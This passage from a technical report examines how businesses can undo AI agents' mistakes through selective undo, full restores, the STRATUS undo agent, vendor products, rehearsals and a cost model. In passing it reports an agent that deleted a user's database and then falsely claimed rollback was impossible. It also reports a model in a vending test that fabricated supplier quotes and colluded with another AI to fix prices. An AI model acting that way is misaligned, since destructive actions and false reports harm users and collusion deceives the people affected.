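Rollbacks sometimes destroyed the user's own work, as when a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost uncommitted changes. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. According to Hapuarachchi, both tools did what their developers had built them to do. A test that only checked whether the command ran would therefore have passed both.

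None of the 25 reports on logs describes an outright failure. A saved transcript or event log let users find what had gone wrong and repair it. That is encouraging for selective undo, which also starts from a log, although in these cases a person worked out the repair.

These figures aren't failure rates. In 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which are mostly complaints that software doesn't work. A developer whose undo works has little reason to file one, so the public record probably overstates failure. The difference between the figures for logs and rollbacks may be more reliable than either figure, because both figures come from similar sources. But users may be quicker to report an undo that lost their work than a log that didn't help.

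None of the 38 harnesses and runtimes can offset an agent's external effects. Langflow and Letta reverse some of their own writes when a later step fails, but not what the agent has done elsewhere. Reporting bias can't explain this lack of compensation, because the finding is about what the software offers.

Three of the 12 research systems had their compensation tested on benchmarks. But Hapuarachchi found no public report of real-world use for 11 of the 12. The exception, AgentScope, is a general framework for building agents, and the report comes from its own vendor.

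### What the research leaves unmeasured

*Always-On Agents*, the June 2026 survey, found rollback in 27 of 435 works, but no reports of how often recovery from corrupted data succeeds or what resources it takes. The count of 27 may be generous because it combines systems that revert a fact in the agent's memory, systems that offset the finished steps of an incomplete task, and systems that undo an external effect such as a payment. The last kind matters most for business records and is the rarest. Interest is growing, though. None of the works from before 2025 had a rollback mechanism, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026.

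The survey doesn't claim to cover everything. *Crab*, for example, did measure how often an agent recovered, though from crashes rather than mistakes.

The popular benchmarks AppWorld and τ-bench, which test agents on simulated apps and customer service, check whether an agent's action was right but not whether anyone could reverse a wrong one.

*Always-On Agents* proposes planting faults in a working system, including poisoned entries, outdated facts, half-finished writes and retries that rely on an expired permission. The tester would then measure how often recovery succeeds, how much data it loses, and how much time and computing it takes. External effects, such as repeated payments, need separate checks. The survey also found no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent, so two researchers could report success rates that measure different things.

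### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested an undo mechanism as part of *STRATUS*, a team of agents that repairs failures in cloud services without waiting for an engineer. One agent detects the failure, a second diagnoses it, and a third tries to fix it. A fourth, the undo agent, reverses any attempted fix that makes the service worse.

To judge whether a fix has made things worse, STRATUS computes a severity score:

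severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each attempt works as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state of the service and its severity.
2. It runs a plan of up to 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS adds an entry to a stack (a list that a program reads from the newest entry to the oldest) with the command, the resource it affects and that resource's state.
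3. If the service hasn't crashed and its severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent goes through the stack and restores each resource, starting with the latest change.

In one example, the repair agent moves programs off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 24, then to 30. The undo agent restores the old version, which brings severity back to 15.

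Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression and prove that it puts an upper limit on severity between plans. STRATUS keeps a plan only if severity is no higher at the end than at the start, and reversing a plan returns the service to its state before that plan. A service that starts with a severity of 15 can therefore never be above 15 between plans.

The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make that more likely, STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a program keeps its own data or communicates with outside services.

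With OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed nine of the 13 simulated cloud failures in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with six for the next best agent. It was also slower and more expensive, averaging 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem against 223 seconds and $0.21. On ITBench, another set of simulated cloud failures, it fixed nine of 18 (50%), while the benchmark's own agent succeeded 9.2% of the time.

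The more useful test for this topic removed the undo while keeping the same model and the same 13 AIOpsLab problems:

| Version of STRATUS | Failures fixed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Further attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Further attempts, each after an undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |

Trying again helped little unless STRATUS first removed the effects of the failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but a difference of six problems is hard to dismiss. The ITBench result is weaker evidence. In eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS got the service working by restarting failed programs. This worked because the planted faults disappeared after a restart, whereas a wrong setting or broken hardware would remain.

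The benchmarks measured whether the service became healthy again, but not whether the undo left everyone else's work intact. STRATUS lets only one of its agents make changes at a time and has no method for handling simultaneous changes. If a human engineer changed the same resource during a failed repair, the undo would presumably overwrite that change.

The severity score would also miss many business errors. The shop's 900 wrong prices trigger no alerts and leave every machine healthy, so STRATUS would keep them.

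The undo agent currently reverses the whole plan. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version that would be closer to selective undo, with a model choosing which actions to reverse. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists STRATUS's rollback among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Commercial undo products

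Several backup companies sell products for reversing agents' mistakes. Their announcements make broad promises but reveal little about what happens to later work.

In August 2025, Rubrik announced Agent Rewind, a product that it says records each agent's actions, traces them back to the prompt that caused them, and lets the user undo the changes. In one of Rubrik's examples, an agent that prepares price quotes edits a sales record and accidentally breaks the link between a deal and the customer's account.

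The announcement promises a rewind to "a safe and recent recovery point". That sounds more like restoring a saved state than reversing single actions, and the post doesn't explain what would happen if a salesperson had edited the same record since. At launch, the connections to Salesforce's, Microsoft's and Amazon's tools for building agents were still only planned, and customers could only join a waiting list.

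Cohesity describes something closer to a conventional restore. According to SecurityBrief Asia, its product, Agent Resilience, can automatically trigger a point-in-time restore when an agent behaves oddly or breaks a policy. In its announcement in TechIntelPro, *Cohesity and ServiceNow Partner to Deliver Real-Time Recovery for Enterprise AI Agents*, the company promises to return both the agent and the systems it operates to a trusted state. It also mentions recovering data "precisely". But unless the restore covers only the damaged records, it will discard later work, so a false alarm could destroy good data.

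Cohesity's *Agent resilience in practice* (2026) opens with an example from a test called Vending-Bench Arena, in which the model Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers and agreed with a competing AI to fix prices. In a real business, restoring a database couldn't fully repair the harm, because a supplier who had been given a false quote would still remember it.

Commvault makes the broadest claim for its product AgentRecover, which it lists under the description "Recovery from rogue agent actions" (Commvault, 2026). In *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery* (Kovar, 2026), Tim Zonca, a marketing vice president at the company, says the product continually searches for agents, maps the tools and data sources they use, and can roll back a harmful change along with everything that depends on it. In November, AgentRecover added support for agents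 built on Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock, while support for Google's Vertex was still planned.

Rolling back "everything, including all the dependencies" could repair the forecast and staffing plan in HYCU's example, but it could also remove the account executive's notes. A customer would need to know whether the product reverses dependent effects one by one or returns whole systems to an earlier time.

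Commvault's *Identity Rollback* page describes a narrower function that more clearly resembles selective undo. It covers Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many companies keep user accounts and permissions. An administrator can see in a log who changed what, when and from where, and can reverse an unwanted change directly from that log. If an agent wrongly gave one employee access to payroll, the administrator could presumably reverse that change without changing anyone else's account.

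Apart from that product page, these descriptions come from announcements, interviews and marketing posts, which are weaker evidence than a manual explaining how a product handles conflicts. None of them cites an independent test, and Hapuarachchi studied harnesses and runtimes, not backup products. A customer should ask each vendor to demonstrate an undo on a record that somebody has edited since the agent changed it.

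### A rehearsal on disposable data

An operator can test any of these methods by planting an error in a copy of the system and trying to undo it. Asking the agent whether recovery is possible is not a reliable test. Vanlightly describes a case in which an agent deleted a user's database and told him a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and got his data back.

In the shop, a rehearsal could work like this:

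1. Set up a copy of the database and fill it with invented customers and orders. Replace the card company and the mail server with stand-ins that record each request but contact nobody.
2. Make a second copy, the reference, which will never receive the error.
3. Start a script that sends the same 20 writes a minute to both copies, including orders, stock counts and price changes.
4. Plant the error in the first copy by having the agent's harness divide 900 prices by ten. Using the agent's own account and tools ensures that the error leaves the same log entries as a real one.
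5. Write an answer key that lists every wrong price and every order, email or report that used one.
6. After an hour, tell the staff only that some prices look wrong. They should have to find out when the error began.
7. Let them stop the agent, trace the effects and run the undo while the script keeps writing.
8. Compare the repaired copy with the reference and the answer key.

The reference copy shows what would have happened without the error, and *Baseline* defines a correct undo as one that produces that result. The script must store each discount as a percentage, not a finished price, so that the reference copy shows the right sale price for each garden product.

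Some differences will remain even after a perfect undo. For example, a customer who paid the wrong price in the damaged copy paid the right one in the reference. Staff should check such orders against the answer key and confirm that the stand-in card company received the right refunds. They can ignore harmless differences, such as when each copy saved an order.

Keeping the script running during the undo matters because colleagues won't stop work in a real incident. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments did not include this case.

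### What to measure

Two of the measures are simple shares:

- bad changes removed ÷ bad changes planted
- later writes kept ÷ later writes made

Suppose the script makes 1,200 writes before the undo starts. In 30 of them, staff discount a product whose price the agent had damaged. Three methods would give these results:

| Method | Wrong prices removed | Later writes kept | Discounts on damaged products kept |
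|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time recovery to just before the error | 900 of 900 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 30 |
| Writing back every old price | 900 of 900 | 1,170 of 1,200 | 0 of 30 |
| Writing back a price only if it is still the agent's | 870 of 900 | 1,200 of 1,200 | 30 of 30 |

Writing back every old price overwrites every later discount on the damaged prices. It still keeps 97.5% of later work, but only because most of the later writes had nothing to do with those prices. The operator should therefore report later edits to damaged records separately.

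The third method leaves 30 prices for staff to correct. These should count as unrepaired until someone has decided what each should be, and the total should include the time staff spend on them.

The operator compares the dependent effects that staff found with those in the answer key. If the key lists the 12 orders and the price list sent to the comparison website, and staff find only the orders, they have missed one of 13 effects. The operator should also count the unaffected orders that staff marked as affected, because staff could avoid missing any effects by marking everything.

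Recovery time should run from when staff learn of the error until somebody has checked the repair. Timing each stage separately helps, because a fast undo is of little use if tracing takes all day. The shop should also record how long the checkout was closed.

A single successful rehearsal is weak evidence that an undo works. If the undo fails with the same probability *p* each time, it will succeed in all ten of ten independent rehearsals with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. At *p* = 0.26 this is about 5%, so ten successes in a row rule out only failure rates above roughly 26%, at 95% confidence. Thirty successes in a row lower that limit to about 10%.

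The errors should also vary from one rehearsal to the next. An undo that handles overwritten prices may fail when the agent deletes products, adds false ones, or makes 50 mistakes among 850 correct changes. A rehearsal should sometimes use a subagent or a shell command, since several harnesses don't record everything they do. The operator can delay discovery of the errors by a day or a week, using the script to replay a week's writes in a few minutes.

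### Cases that should fail

Sometimes the right response is to refuse. If the log has expired, for example, an undo program may find no changes to reverse and report that it has finished successfully. A rehearsal should include obstacles that the program can't overcome, to check that it stops and explains why:

| Obstacle | Correct response | Dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| No before-image for ten of the products | Restore the other prices and list the ten | Guess the missing prices or leave them blank |
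| A log that has passed its deletion date | Report that the records are gone and suggest a backup | Find nothing to reverse and report success |
| An undo account that loses its permission halfway | Cancel the whole undo and report the reason | Leave some prices restored and others wrong |
| A deleted product whose supplier no longer exists | Ask a person what to do | Restore a product that refers to nothing |
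| A card company that stops replying during a refund | Mark the refund as unknown and check later | Send it again as a new request |

DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents* explains that a user can return an agent to an earlier version only if everything that version needs is still available. If the user has since deleted its knowledge bases, the collections of documents it consults, DigitalOcean doesn't allow the rollback.

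The agent's permissions need a separate test. The operator gives the agent a permission, saves a checkpoint, revokes the permission and restores the checkpoint. The agent then tries an action that requires the permission, and the harness or the database should reject it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of checkpoints in agent systems, found that restoring a checkpoint correctly doesn't guarantee a secure recovery, because the conditions that justified a permission may no longer hold.

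The shop should repeat the rehearsal whenever it updates the harness, gives the agent a new tool or changes the database's structure. Hapuarachchi notes that harnesses change every week, so an undo that worked in an earlier rehearsal may not cover a tool added since.

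## Choosing between selective undo and a full restore

The shop learns from its rehearsals how long each method takes and how often its undo misses damage. It can use those figures to estimate which method would cost less after a given error. Staff don't need an estimate when the log is unreliable or no database is left to repair.

### How the two methods compare

| | Selective undo | Full restore |
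|---|---|---|
| Work lost | Little or none, unless staff reverse the wrong changes | Everything written since the chosen moment |
| Downtime | Short for the reversal, longer if tracing is slow | Often grows with the amount of data |
| Completeness | Removes only the damage that staff can find | Removes all later damage inside the restored system |
| Storage and running cost | Before-images, and a record of reads for tracing | Backups, which the company needs anyway |
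| Skill | Somebody who understands the data and its dependencies | Somebody who can follow a practised procedure |
| What has to be true | The log is complete and names the right agent | The copy is clean and staff can reach it |

Restoring a backup requires knowing very little about what the agent did. If the backup predates the error, restoring it removes even damage that nobody has noticed. Selective undo depends on an accurate log. Damage from an unlogged action stays in place, and staff may reverse someone's legitimate work if the log attributes it to the wrong source.

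Peng and colleagues tested how much selective undo depends on tracing writes to the right source. They attacked a website while 30 simulated users kept it busy for a minute. The database recorded about 5,400 writes in that time, and the attack caused two of them. SANARE, an older recovery tool that uses machine learning to match writes to the requests that caused them, attributed 15 writes to the attack and reversed them all, including 13 legitimate ones. Ancora, the researchers' own system, identified only the two that the attack had caused.

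A website usually gives each request its own database connection until the request finishes, so Ancora attributes any write on that connection during that time to that request. This fails if another program between the website and the database shares out the connections. Ancora also assumes that an attacker can't alter its log. Across ten web applications it was 99.9% accurate, and its few errors occurred when the logging tool lost events under heavy load.

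Ancora's detailed recording made the websites up to 19.8% slower to respond and stored an average of 580 kilobytes per request. At that rate, the shop would store about 16 gigabytes a day if each of its 20 writes a minute came from a separate request, not counting visits that only read a page. A log of just the old and new values, at half a kilobyte per write, would need about 14 megabytes a day. This smaller log is enough to reverse the agent's price changes, but staff couldn't use it to trace an intruder through the shop's files and programs.

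Backups also take up space. According to Replit, the history kept for point-in-time recovery grows with how much the data changes and how far back the customer wants to go, while daily backups grow with the number of days kept. A short history plus daily backups usually costs less than a long history.

### A simple cost model

The cost of each method after an error is roughly:

- restore cost = downtime + re-entering lost writes
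- undo cost = downtime + reviewing conflicts + *p* × harm

Here *p* is the probability that the undo misses damage a restore would have removed, and the harm is what that damage would cost the shop.

Suppose that a minute of downtime costs the shop €100, re-entering a lost write costs €1, and reviewing a conflict costs €10. Missed damage would cost €20,000. All these figures are invented. Staff notice the wrong prices at 15:00 and can either restore the database to just before 14:00 or undo the agent's changes:

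| | Full restore | Selective undo |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 45 minutes × €100 = €4,500 | 10 minutes × €100 = €1,000 |
| Staff work | 1,200 writes × €1 = €1,200 | 30 reviews × €10 = €300 |
| Missed damage | – | *p* × €20,000 |
| Total | €5,700 | €1,300 + *p* × €20,000 |

Undo is cheaper, and the shop should prefer it, as long as *p*, the chance of missing something important, is below (5,700 − 1,300) ÷ 20,000 = 0.22, or about one in five.

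The result depends heavily on the restore time. If a restore takes only five minutes, it costs €1,700, and the threshold falls to 0.02. At two minutes, the recovery time that Eswaran claims for Veeam's customers, it would be 0.005. A company that pays for faster restores therefore has less reason to use selective undo, provided that it can re-enter lost work cheaply. Other assumptions matter too:

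| Change to the example | Undo is cheaper while *p* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| The restore takes 5 minutes | 0.02 |
| The restore takes 5 minutes and each lost write costs €5 | 0.26 |
| Staff notice after one minute, with 20 later writes and no conflicts | 0.18 |
| Missed damage costs €100,000 | 0.04 |
| 500 prices need review | Never |

No published study gives a value for *p*. The public reports that Hapuarachchi collected can't be used to estimate it, because few of the tools in them attempted anything like the shop's undo. The shop has to estimate *p* from its own rehearsals. Thirteen rehearsals in a row without missed damage would rule out a value above 0.22 with 95% confidence. Ruling out a value above 0.02 would take 149, which is more than a shop is likely to run. If the shop's restores take five minutes, it will probably never have enough evidence to show that undo is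 the better choice.

Damage that neither method repairs doesn't count towards *p*. For example, the comparison website still shows the wrong prices after a full restore, so staff have to correct it either way.

### Costs that the model leaves out

The model omits refunds, which take less work after a selective undo than after a full restore because the shop still has its order records. Including them would make undo look better.

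The standing cost of recording has the opposite effect, because the shop pays it even in years when the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose recording costs €5,000 a year and *p* is 0.05. Undo then saves €5,700 − €2,300 = €3,400 per error, so recording pays for itself only if the shop has about three such errors every two years. This matters when deciding whether to set up recording. Once an error has happened, the money is already spent and shouldn't affect which method staff use.

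The model also treats a restore as certain to work. A backup may be damaged, as TV4's was, or staff may restore to a point after the error began. Adding the probability of a failed restore, multiplied by its cost, would raise the threshold for *p*.

Restore fees usually matter less. Commvault's *Release notes for Clumio* list a price of $0.02 per gigabyte for one type of restore from March 2026. At that rate, restoring two terabytes costs about $41, which is less than the shop loses in half a minute of downtime.

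### Restoring only part of a system

An operator can also restore less than the whole system. The smallest useful unit is often a single file, as in Baude's recovery of his lecture notes. *Survivor* (2019) describes a way to restore a larger unit on computers under attack. It restores the affected service (a program that runs in the background) and the files that service has changed, and leaves other services alone. The affected service and its files return to the last state saved before the first alarm, so if the alarm comes late, the restored state may already contain damage.

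In a database, the unit may be a table or a partition, a group of records that share a key, such as all of one customer's records. Restoring just one partition can be awkward. For DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database, AWS's *Restoring a DynamoDB table to a point in time* shows a restore that writes the old data to a new table. According to Commvault's *Clumio Backtrack for Amazon DynamoDB*, teams then copy the affected records back into the live table and delete the new one.

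Clumio, a backup company owned by Commvault, demonstrated a shorter route in September 2026. In *Backup Is Commoditised. Recovery Is Not*, Magee (2026) describes how its presenters built a fictitious film app and then broke it. In one scenario, faulty code, which could have come from a person or an AI agent, damaged several partitions at different times. One customer's data was last good at 1:01 pm and another's at 2:10 pm, and somebody reported the fault at 2:30 pm. Clumio's product restored each damaged partition in place to the time when its data was last good.

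Restoring the whole table to 1:01 pm would have erased 89 minutes of every customer's work. Restoring each damaged partition to its own time would have erased 89 minutes for the first customer, 20 for the second, and nothing for customers with undamaged partitions. Separate times would also help with the agent that got addresses wrong over three hours, because no single moment was right for all its records. However, this method still restores each damaged partition in full, which discards legitimate changes along with the bad ones. Staff also need to know when each partition was last good. The demonstration shows that the feature exists, but it is weak evidence of how well the feature works in a busy company, because Clumio designed the app and the faults.

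Parts of a system restored to different times may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the shop's staff add a new kettle at 14:30 and three customers order it. If staff then restore only the product table to 14:00, the kettle's record disappears and the three orders refer to a product that doesn't exist. Partitions that hold separate customers' data are less likely to have this problem, because they seldom refer to each other.

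### Taking the correct values from a copy

Restoring a copy beside the live system is the best alternative when the database is mostly sound but the log lacks the old values. The shop's staff can compare the copy with the live prices. Even without a log, they may recognise the agent's mistake by its pattern, since each wrong price is a tenth of the old one after rounding. They can correct those 870 or so products automatically and check the other differences by hand, including the 12 garden products, where a colleague's discount has changed the ratio.

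This avoids the 45 minutes of downtime, but building the copy still takes 45 minutes. If the checkout stays open, the shop will take about nine more orders at wrong prices during that time. The temporary copy can leave out the table's secondary indexes, which are extra structures for searching it in different ways. AWS notes that a restore without them can be faster and cheaper.

Some products can extract individual records directly from a backup. Commvault's *Amazon DynamoDB restores* describes how to filter records by key or other fields and export them to a file. Staff can then inspect the old values before changing the live table.

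Ancora combines a full restore with selective undo. It restores a snapshot known to be clean, lists every database command since then, removes those that came from the attack, and runs the rest again in their original order. With 1,000 database operations, recovery took nine seconds on average and 46 seconds for the slowest application. This method keeps work done after the snapshot, but it still depends on the log to separate good commands from bad ones.

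Like any method that re-runs later steps, it would price the garden products correctly only if the log recorded the 10% discount, not just the final price.

### A decision procedure

Staff should first stop the agent and save a copy of the current system, in case they choose the wrong method. Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, automatically saves a copy before each rollback so that the user can reverse the rollback. On Replit, restoring a daily backup doesn't delete the current data, but the customer needs the company's support staff to recover that data.

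The next step is to go through this list and stop at the first description that fits:

1. **The storage or the whole database is gone.** Cancel the deletion if the service allows it. Otherwise restore a backup from somewhere the agent couldn't reach.
2. **An attacker may have controlled the agent or used its credentials.** Do a full restore onto clean machines from a copy that predates the break-in. The attacker may have altered the log or left another way in.
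3. **Nobody has added any work since the error.** Do a full restore, which loses nothing and needs no tracing.
4. **The damage covers most of the system.** Do a full restore, then bring back later work from the saved copy where possible.
5. **The log is incomplete.** If staff can recognise the damaged records in another way, they can take the correct values from a restored copy. If they can't tell how far the damage extends, they should do a full restore.
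6. **The log identifies the agent's changes and holds the old values.** Use selective undo, unless the cost model shows that a restore would be cheaper.

The wrong prices in the shop fit the last description because the log is complete, the damage is limited to 900 records, and the database holds an hour of later work. The PocketOS case would have fit the first description.

SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide for programmers who use agents, gives a shorter procedure for code. If a change fails its tests and affects one file, the programmer restores that file. If it affects several files and its extent is clear, the programmer returns to the previous commit. If the extent is unknown, the programmer rolls everything back and then investigates. This works well when the agent has worked alone on its own branch. In a shared database, rolling everything back before investigating would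 discard other people's work, so staff should first spend a few minutes trying to determine the extent of the damage.

### Whether easy undo encourages riskier delegation

People sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risks. If staff know they can reverse an agent's mistakes, they may give it wider access, check it less often and assign it more dangerous tasks. Some vendors encourage this. The backup company Rewind argues in *When AI gets something wrong, how far does it spread?* that engineering teams able to restore their data can "take the limits off". Anthropic made a milder case for its checkpoints in *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*, saying they would let users attempt more ambitious tasks, but it also advised users to keep using version control.

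More delegation isn't harmful in itself, because people benefit from the agents' extra work. With *p* at 0.05, the shop's error costs €2,300 to fix with selective undo and €5,700 with a full restore. The shop could therefore give the agent almost two and a half times as much similar work before its mistakes cost more in total than they did with restores. But if staff also let the agent send emails and payments because they trust the undo, they take on risks that the undo doesn't reduce.

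Some evidence suggests that undo makes agents more useful. STRATUS repaired three times as many simulated cloud failures when it undid each failed attempt before trying again. The test did not measure how much people were willing to delegate.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people delegate more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. This suggests that users switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, an approach that depends more on being able to repair what the agent has already done. The study doesn't show that undo caused the change, because Anthropic introduced checkpoints at about the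 time these users began to sign up, so there was no similar group without checkpoints to compare them with.

The same study examined almost a million tool calls made through Anthropic's API and classed only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. This is far below the share of tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled irreversible, partly because agents use harmless tools much more often than dangerous ones. If the figure is right, undo could cover most of what agents do. However, a model classified the calls without full knowledge of each customer's system, and 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls.

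Two experiments with students give conflicting evidence on whether people consider reversibility when they delegate. In one of them, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They trusted it least when it emailed a professor (an average of 3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). People this cautious about irreversible actions might well delegate more if they could undo them. But the email was also visible to someone else, so we can't tell whether visibility or irreversibility made the students cautious, and no undo could have recalled it.

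*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that people were more cautious about delegating destructive tasks to an AI assistant. The study gave 50 students a website to manage and an assistant they could use or ignore. The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages for each task that involved deleting something, about the same as for tasks that only involved reading. Differences between individual students accounted for about half the variation in how much they used it. If people ignore the danger of an action, making it reversible may not change how often they delegate it. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive, because counting messages doesn't show how carefully somebody used the assistant. The students were also deleting test data, so they had little reason to worry.

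A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups the same agent, let only one group undo the agent's actions, and compare the work completed and the total harm. None of these studies did that, so the objection remains plausible but unproven. Dizon and colleagues recommend that designers build confirmations, previews and reversible operations into the agent's tools instead of relying on users to be careful. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. A company can follow both recommendations by giving an agent more freedom only where the company has rehearsed the recovery, and by still requiring approval for payments and messages.

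### Why backups are still necessary

Selective undo needs an existing system to repair, so it can't help if a disk fails, a data centre burns down or an agent deletes the whole database. The log can't replace the database, because it holds only the values the agent changed and not the thousands of records the agent never touched. PocketOS got its data back because a full copy had survived.

Recovery records also expire. Claude Code deletes its file copies after about 30 days by default, so a user who discovers an error after two months needs another source. Veeam's *What Is AI Rollback?* says that undoing an agent's actions depends on reliable backups and doesn't replace them. Veeam sells both backup and rollback products, but the claim is sound because a backup can supply an old value that nobody logged.

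The backups should be immutable, so that nobody can change or delete them before a set date, even with an administrator's password. At least one copy should be in a separate account. Clumio warns that DynamoDB's built-in protection is in the customer's own AWS account, where an agent or intruder with enough access might reach it. The company sells an alternative, Secure Vault, which keeps a copy outside the customer's control. According to Magee, the presenters advised restoring to a new AWS account after a cyberattack and to a different region after a regional failure.

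A separate copy takes longer to restore because the shop has to transfer the data back. The shop could therefore keep recent snapshots close to the database for ordinary mistakes and a slower, protected copy for disasters. It should keep a backup of the agent's log with the protected copy.
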